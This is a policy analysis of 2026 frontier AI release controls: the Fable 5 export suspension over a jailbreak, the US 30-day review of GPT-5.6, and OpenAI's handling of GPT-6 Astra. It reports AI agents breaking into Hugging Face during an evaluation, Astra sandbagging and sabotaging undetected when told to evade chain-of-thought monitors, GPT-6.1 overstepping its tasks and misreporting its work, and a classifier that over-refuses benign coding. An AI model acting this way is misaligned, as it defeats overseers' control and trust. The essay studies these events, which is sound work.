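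The offence might instead have been failing to repair the jailbreak. Officials say they asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A rule requiring such repairs would let releases continue as long as developers had a realistic amount of time to make them. Ninety minutes would not be enough to train and test a new classifier, which took Anthropic just under three weeks.

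Commerce's eventual decision also counts against a literal reading of Anthropic's claim. Commerce let Fable 5 return even though Anthropic expected people to find additional narrow jailbreaks, so it cannot have been demanding a model with no jailbreaks.

Anthropic's complaint about unequal treatment is harder to answer. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a bypass, a standard based on that work should have covered it too, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but a published threshold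 would have made that suspicion much easier to test.

On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members asked for such a threshold in a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked what would end the restriction, on what timetable, and who would decide.

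### The case for acting first

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export attorney's defense of the government. The attorney argues that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, they should stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards.

Anthropic's own reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April supports this. When a credible partner that had invested in Anthropic reported a weakness in the safeguards, the same reasoning called for caution until someone had established how serious it was. Officials could do little to check Anthropic's reassurances within hours, and the company had an obvious interest in giving them because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could also reverse a mistaken shutdown by switching the hosted model back on, but nobody could take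 back an exploit that an attacker had already obtained. Very few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had been patched by then.

That is a good case for a suspension of a few days. It is a weaker case for the 18 days the suspension lasted, because Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked this claim fairly quickly. Lutnick's letter set no deadline for the testers to report.

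The argument also fits Fable 5 much better than Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way past safeguards that were partly left out of Mythos 5 by design, so the bypass gave Glasswing partners little they did not already have. Withdrawing Mythos 5 mostly took a tool away from vetted defenders. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter did cite a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, but according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and Rozenshtein points out that they could include researchers needed to fix the problem.

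According to FOX Business, the government had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce acted before anyone could have set up the order's testing process. Without that process, officials could defend improvising, but Anthropic had no procedure to follow either.

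### What ended the suspension

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He allowed Anthropic to give access to Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

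By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. It says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the rate as 99.9%, which does not appear in Anthropic's post. The difference between one failure in a hundred and one in a thousand matters if an attacker can keep retrying. Both figures cover only one known technique, and other ways of disguising the same request could succeed at a different rate.

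CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards. Anthropic reports that they examined both the old and new versions and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the endorsement is strange, because the old safeguards' weakness had supposedly justified the order. The blocked technique is then the only published technical difference between the Fable 5 that Commerce shut down and the one it approved.

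DW, drawing on a copy of the 30 June letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic also promised the government it would detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own post, Anthropic is more specific. It will give government partners early access, before broad release, to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard.

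| Condition | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | What rate Commerce required, if it required one |
| CAISI testing | Anthropic's summary of the verdict | The tests, the results and the pass mark |
| Commitments | Three headings from the letter and Anthropic's longer list | The exact terms, and what would breach them |
| Return of the controls | Commerce may reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments | What change of circumstances would be enough |

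The law firm Spencer Fane observes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the controls and no standard for other companies. A competitor that wanted to avoid the same treatment could copy Anthropic's promises but would not know how strong its safeguards had to be.

The new classifier also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic's blocking rate suggests she was wrong about the fix. She seems to have been right that it would weaken the model for defence, and she titled a later post *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

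Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker public models could also do. If so, the classifier was a poor trade, because attackers could get the same help from those models while programmers using Fable 5 for legitimate repairs ran into more refusals. The classifier is easier to justify if the bypass could have drawn more than routine help from Fable 5 on harder code, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published a test of that.

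In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route.

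## GPT-5.6 and the US government's 30-day review

The voluntary route that Kessler mentioned comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a process through which AI developers could show the government their most capable models before release. OpenAI went through an improvised version with GPT-5.6 in June and July, while the agencies were still designing the official one. They finished around 1 August, and the White House has kept the process secret.

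### What section 3 provides

Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, deals only with hacking ability. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

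Developers can then take three optional steps. They can ask whether a model they are still developing is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to give it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30-day period runs before the first outside company gets the model, but press accounts often misplace it. Breaking Defense (2026) described it as running before publication, and the Associated Press story by O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, as running before public release. A developer may face two waits, one while only the government has access and another while only trusted partners do, and the order limits only the first. A company could therefore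 give the government the full 30 days, spend six months with trusted partners, and still comply.

An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, and some called for as few as 14. The order gives no reason for choosing 30. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may be too short to identify a model's risks, and that it will miss any model whose developer declines to take part.

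Set against the five things that a rule on delay has to fix, section 3 is fairly thin.

| Element | What section 3 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger threshold | A classified cyber benchmark, applied by the NSA director | How a developer can predict the result, and how soon it gets an answer |
| Review clock | Up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners | What starts the clock, whether anyone can extend it, and how long the partner stage lasts |
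| Clearance | Nothing | What the government has to find, if anything |
| Default at expiry | No express rule | Whether silence means that the developer may go ahead |
| Who decides | The NSA director on coverage, government and developer together on partners | Who declares the review finished |

Suppose Northlight, the invented company from the first section, gives the government access to Heron on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on 31 March. On 20 March, its engineers retrain Heron to fix a weakness the testers found. The testers might get another 30 days with the new version, or only the 11 that remain. If they have reported nothing by 31 March, Northlight has to guess whether to wait.

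On one reading, these gaps do not matter, because section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. If taking part really is optional, the 30 days only limit how much time the government may ask for. Northlight can release Heron on day 31, or even on day 3, and the order needs no clearance test because nobody needs clearance. The gaps become serious only if developers believe that they cannot launch without the government's agreement.

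They had some reason to believe it. Section 3(c) restricts only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose review ran to day 50 could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit.

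### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June in three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, around 20 companies got access, all of them approved by the government. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would have to approve each customer.

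By then OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, including at Altman's White House meetings in early June. The timing slightly resembles the order's two stages, a month for the government and then a period for trusted partners, although briefings differ from access for testing and the agencies had until 1 August to decide which models the process covered. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

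Most of what is public about the model's abilities comes from OpenAI's own tests, summarised in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while using about a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it did not reach "Critical", the cyber threshold in the company's safety policy.

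Those results don't establish how dangerous Sol was. On one benchmark, it roughly equalled Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged in April to be too risky for public release. The browser result is more reassuring, but it cannot be compared with Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits, because Anthropic ran that test on flaws that had already been patched. OpenAI cautioned that benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

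OpenAI's safeguards include classifiers that, in higher-risk cases, can pause Sol's answer when they detect a possible violation, while a larger model reviews the conversation. To test its safeguards, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in A100 chips. Outside experts were to continue red-teaming during the preview. The announcement does not say how many jailbreaks the search found or how hard they were to find, so readers can't tell from the 700,000 hours how strong the safeguards are.

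Much less is known about the government's tests. Axios reported that officials supported a wider launch if no concerns came up during an additional testing period. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any government testers or include any government test results, and nobody seems to have published what would have counted as a concern.

The restriction also covered all three versions, which is odd. By OpenAI's account, Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, and cost half as much. If Terra was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, keeping it from the public protected nobody. Officials may have had a reason to hold it back, though, since OpenAI reported strong gains in cyber ability for Terra and Luna too when they spent longer reasoning. With a published threshold, someone would have had to check each version separately.

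On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Neither side appears to have published a reason. When Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5, outsiders could read about a new classifier and see Anthropic's summary of the government testers' conclusions. There is no equivalent account of what, if anything, changed for GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 8 July. The known facts are consistent with the testers having looked for problems and found none, but also with the return of Fable 5 on 1 July having made it awkward to keep holding back a competitor.

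OpenAI cooperated but wrote that it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, and 13 days is a short time for a defender to wait. The objection is stronger if every future model faces a similar wait with no fixed end. In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave uncertainty about Sol's abilities as a reason for a phased release, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's complaint that the company would otherwise have launched to everyone that day.

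### The August framework

The agencies completed the permanent process by their deadline. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. On 4 August officials presented the finished framework at a White House meeting that Meta and Nvidia also attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

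Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about these briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A source told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" has a clear definition. If so, even companies that have read the framework may know little more than anyone else about whether it covers their next model. They can ask, but section 3 sets no deadline for the reply.

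According to Nolan's sources, developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want a version as close to launch-ready as possible rather than one from partway through training. A near-final model is better for judging safeguards, which developers often finish last, but any problem the testers find will come up just before the planned launch, when a delay is most disruptive for the developer. The sources also say that a group of administration officials will run the review instead of a single agency. A developer waiting for an answer may therefore have trouble finding out who is responsible for giving one.

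The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports an explicit provision that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. That provision makes very little difference, since a recall would not work anyway. The exemption matters more before release because, as the framework stands, a developer that plans to publish its weights permanently avoids the review that a developer selling access through its own servers can face.

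The administration can partly defend exempting open models from the framework. The most capable open models included China's Kimi K3 and Qwen, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those. A voluntary American review can't reach Chinese laboratories, and applying it only to American open models might lead users to switch to Chinese ones. But this defence holds only while American open models are no more dangerous than the foreign ones already available. Officials seem to have seen the problem, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told the industry on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

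### Who may read the rules

The White House decided to show the framework's details only to companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order does not require this, because it classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official conceding that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

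More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House in September asking it to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint that secrecy favours the largest developers, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the briefings. The complaint is reasonable, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a draft of the framework and their competitors cannot read it. A small developer with no frontier model may not need the framework yet, but it will want to know what to expect before it spends money on training one.

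The choice of trusted partners is just as opaque. The order gives no criteria for selecting them, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government had begun deciding which organisations could have the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* was describing partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

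Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried to get the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request federal records. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group filed its request in August and sued on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed the request to four categories of document. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any of them, even in part.

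The government had to supply an index of the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the entries. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The second record is a draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, that includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The other 28 records, all emails except for one Commerce Department letter, were sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September and identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted.

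The earliest message in these entries is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, which suggests that officials were clearing individual customers five weeks before the framework was ready. They were still doing so in mid-September. The only record the government offered in response to the request for its legal authority was the May draft, which predates both the order and the framework. This would be a serious gap if the government were in practice deciding who may release a model, but a purely voluntary programme doesn't need much legal authority.

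The government's grounds for withholding the framework are also strange. It relied partly on the FOIA exemption for national security, which covers only properly classified information, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But in August an official had referred to the framework as unclassified. The seven pages may contain part of the classified threshold, but officials could black out those lines and release the rest. The government also relied on an exemption for privileged internal documents, including deliberations, which fits poorly with a finished policy that officials had presented to outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November.

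As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government's October letter does not identify the models the framework covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the government has reviewed, whether it kept to 30 days, or whether it asked for changes.

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, might once have filled some of this gap. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report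 informally to a White House office. Supporters hope the move will bring the centre more influence and money, but it also makes the centre's findings harder to treat as independent of an administration that is negotiating with the companies.

### Licensing in all but name?

Critics argue that the government now licenses frontier models, whatever the order provides, because a company needs its permission before selling one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made this argument on the day OpenAI announced the preview. The fullest version is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Its author, Adam Conner, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. He argues that the government removed one company's model from the market,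 then asked another company to limit a launch, chose the customers and told it when it could go ahead. In his view, the government's requests carried an implicit threat after that removal.

Conner calls the export order a stark contradiction of the promise in section 3(c). That is too strong as a legal claim, because section 3(c) limits only section 3 and Commerce acted under export law. But he has a point in practice, because a developer deciding whether to refuse a request cares much more about what the government can do to it than about which statute the government would use.

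A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' AI releases. This denial is defensible if it refers to formal permission, because no law required OpenAI to wait. The government's own index confirms that it approved customers for an early preview, which one could distinguish from approving a public launch. But the distinction would have made little practical difference to OpenAI between 26 June and 9 July, when the model's only customers were the approved ones.

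Just Security argues that a mandatory scheme would need authority from Congress, that the order claims no such authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose a scheme without it. This partly supports the administration, because it is a good reason to take the word "voluntary" seriously as a limit on what the government can openly require. The argument is less help to a company that gives in to an informal request. OpenAI received no order that it could have challenged, and a company that fought such a request in court could spend longer on the lawsuit than GPT-5.6 spent in preview.

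Whether developers can decline the review depends on what happens to one that refuses to take part and launches anyway. No company is publicly known to have tried this with a covered model since the framework was finished. Kessler's warning to Congress in July gave some indication of how the government would respond. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the president's AI task force, was more direct in an interview that Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026) describes second-hand. He said that the government can use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, and that Anthropic came under them two hours after it refused to withdraw a model. If Infobae's account is accurate, developers can decline only by accepting a risk that few of them could bear.

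So the critics are mostly right about closed models from the large American developers. The word "licensing" is misleading in one respect, because these developers bear much of the burden of licensing without the predictability it is supposed to bring. In a real licensing system, applicants know what they have to prove, and those who succeed have some assurance that they can stay on the market. The government cleared OpenAI's release without a published standard.

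The administration has a better case for keeping the threshold and the list of trusted partners secret. If it published the threshold, hostile governments would learn which hacking abilities the NSA worries about, and developers could tune their models to score just below it. The list might show attackers which power companies lacked the best tools. Neither concern justifies hiding when the 30 days begin, who runs the review or what happens on day 31. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* sensibly proposes keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The screen would catch some harmless models, but they could leave the process as soon as the classified tests cleared them.

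Secrecy also makes favouritism impossible to rule out. Conner imagines a president giving his own party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's release while a rival in which his family has invested goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. If partner lists, review dates and reasons all stay secret, even an honest administration cannot prove that it treated everyone alike. In *The Many Open Questions* (13 October 2026), Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect UK AISI, which has tested several frontier models before their release.

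On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four parts: internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside auditors and review by a board committee. None of these is a waiting period before release. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies set themselves deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for putting the four parts in place.

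The administration would like to keep Congress from regulating AI. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November Michael promised the task force would set out all the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". He warned that without a framework that Americans trust, 535 legislators would write a regulation that "could kill the industry". The public is not allowed to read the framework, which makes it hard to trust, though he may be right that Congress would regulate badly.

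## GPT-6 Astra and the companies' own thresholds

Unlike the White House's rules, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), was public. It lists the dangerous capabilities OpenAI will test for and commits the company to precautions if a model reaches them. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. The company released Astra 27 days after reporting this.

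The latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be the one dated 15 April 2025. When OpenAI published a companion document on legal requirements in May 2026, it wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### High and Critical

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. The cybersecurity definitions refer to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers do not yet know about.

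| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws useful in real operations | Secure the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
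| Critical | Without human help, write zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming. If the panel decides that it has, it reviews a second report, which covers the safeguards, and advises whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

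The chief executive, or someone they name, then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The framework has no separate category for a model that might be Critical. Under it, staff should start building safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI must provide extra protection during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical. The framework does not specify whether the halt applies while OpenAI is unsure if a model is Critical.

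### From "cannot rule out" to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI continued some work on the model, pausing only the internal activities that did not yet meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and automatic monitoring of its reasoning for risky actions. OpenAI also said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

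OpenAI was already tightening its security because AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Astra was not involved, but the break-in showed that a model could do damage before it was released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

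OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra OpenAI's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly matched Mythos Preview. Because a model may have seen old flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system.

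This evidence is alarming, but it describes only one browser and one operating system in detail, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI had to judge whether the results would apply to other systems, and it took the cautious view that they would. A company applying a vague threshold to its own product should be cautious, but a less cautious one could have interpreted the same definition the other way.

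The release began on 3 September. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On 5 November it launched a separate version for security work (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). Everyone else got Astra with stronger refusals and monitoring. The monitoring would stop a flagged task outright for customers who had built Astra into their own software, even if the task had nothing to do with security (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

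Much of the published case that Astra was safe enough rested on two results. In tests that used known types of jailbreak on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the July break-in and left surrounding systems open to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol targeted those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

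The second result is encouraging. The first is hard to interpret because the framework calls for a measure of how well each safeguard works and a minimum it must reach, and *Path to Astra* gives no minimum for refusals. An attacker who can keep trying will get past a model that refuses nine times in ten, so most of the protection has to come from the classifiers and account monitoring around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same point about its jailbreak tests, which measured only the model's own refusals.

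OpenAI was open about one safeguard that had become weaker. Its monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. It had not shown a general tendency to do this unprompted, and it respected security limits better than Sol. But OpenAI was releasing its most dangerous model when the monitoring it relied on as a second line of defence had become easier to evade.

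### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. The 2025 version lists detailed controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it seems not to have published an update before Astra appeared.

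*Path to Astra* partly fills the gap. It says that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from writing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But OpenAI published this standard in the same post as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what Astra needed to pass.

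There is also a good argument against a literal halt, which would have stopped some of the work that made Astra safer. Training a model to refuse to help with attacks and to stay within its limits is development too. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. A partial pause that contains the model while engineers fix it is probably better than the rule as written. But the rule said "halt further development", and outsiders didn't learn that this meant a partial pause until OpenAI first had to apply it.

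### GPT-6.1 Astra: a different reason to wait

OpenAI based its next decision on a model's behaviour rather than its hacking ability. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

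A threshold for misuse would miss a model that takes actions nobody requested and leaves them out of its report. Suppose an accountant asks the model to correct one spreadsheet, and the model also changes the payment system that feeds it but reports only the spreadsheet. The request is harmless, so a classifier that looks for harmful requests would not block it. A test of hacking ability would not help either, because the fault lies in the model's behavior. An earlier version with the same skill might have asked permission before changing the payment system.

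The Preparedness Framework addresses misbehaving models only in connection with severe harm. Once a model is High or Critical in some area, OpenAI has to show that the model will not cause a catastrophe by itself, for example because it reliably follows instructions or because monitors would stop it. The April 2025 revision set no threshold for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. It listed this as a subject for research because OpenAI thought the threat was not yet well enough understood. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the current framework.

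An altered payment system is serious for the accountant's employer, but far less serious than thousands of deaths. OpenAI could probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra without breaking its framework, and it deserves some credit for holding the model back anyway. Rai notes that the announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where it has previously unveiled products. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows where "the bar" is.

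OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes system card passages stating that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and OpenAI had to adjust the model's refusals after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well.

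Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since those comparisons are with the older GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI had published no pass mark, so, as with Fable 5, outsiders cannot tell whether the company lowered its standard.

GPT-6.2 was also better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), it ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts on recent V8 and Chrome flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra. In response, OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

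OpenAI has since tried to make its decisions more systematic. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the release, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. This is weaker than the 2025 framework, which has the group review every release it covers, though the difference may just be loose wording.

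### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's rivals have similar frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so the table compares specific versions: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0 (February 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025).

| Company | Threshold | Condition for release | Stated length of delay |
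|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in three areas, including cyber | Leadership accepts that safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | None |
| Anthropic | Levels for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, among others | Anthropic's own assessment of the risk, explained in Risk Reports | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, including cyber, and for AI research | An internal governance body accepts a safety case | None |
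| Meta | High if a model would significantly help to bring about a catastrophe, Critical if it would uniquely enable one | Safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level | None |

All four leave the length of a delay open, which is reasonable if the purpose is to build safeguards, since nobody knows in advance how long that will take. But none of them makes the delay predictable by specifying a measurable result that would end it. Their criteria ("sufficiently minimise", "moderate" and an accepted safety case) all depend on what the company's own people find convincing.

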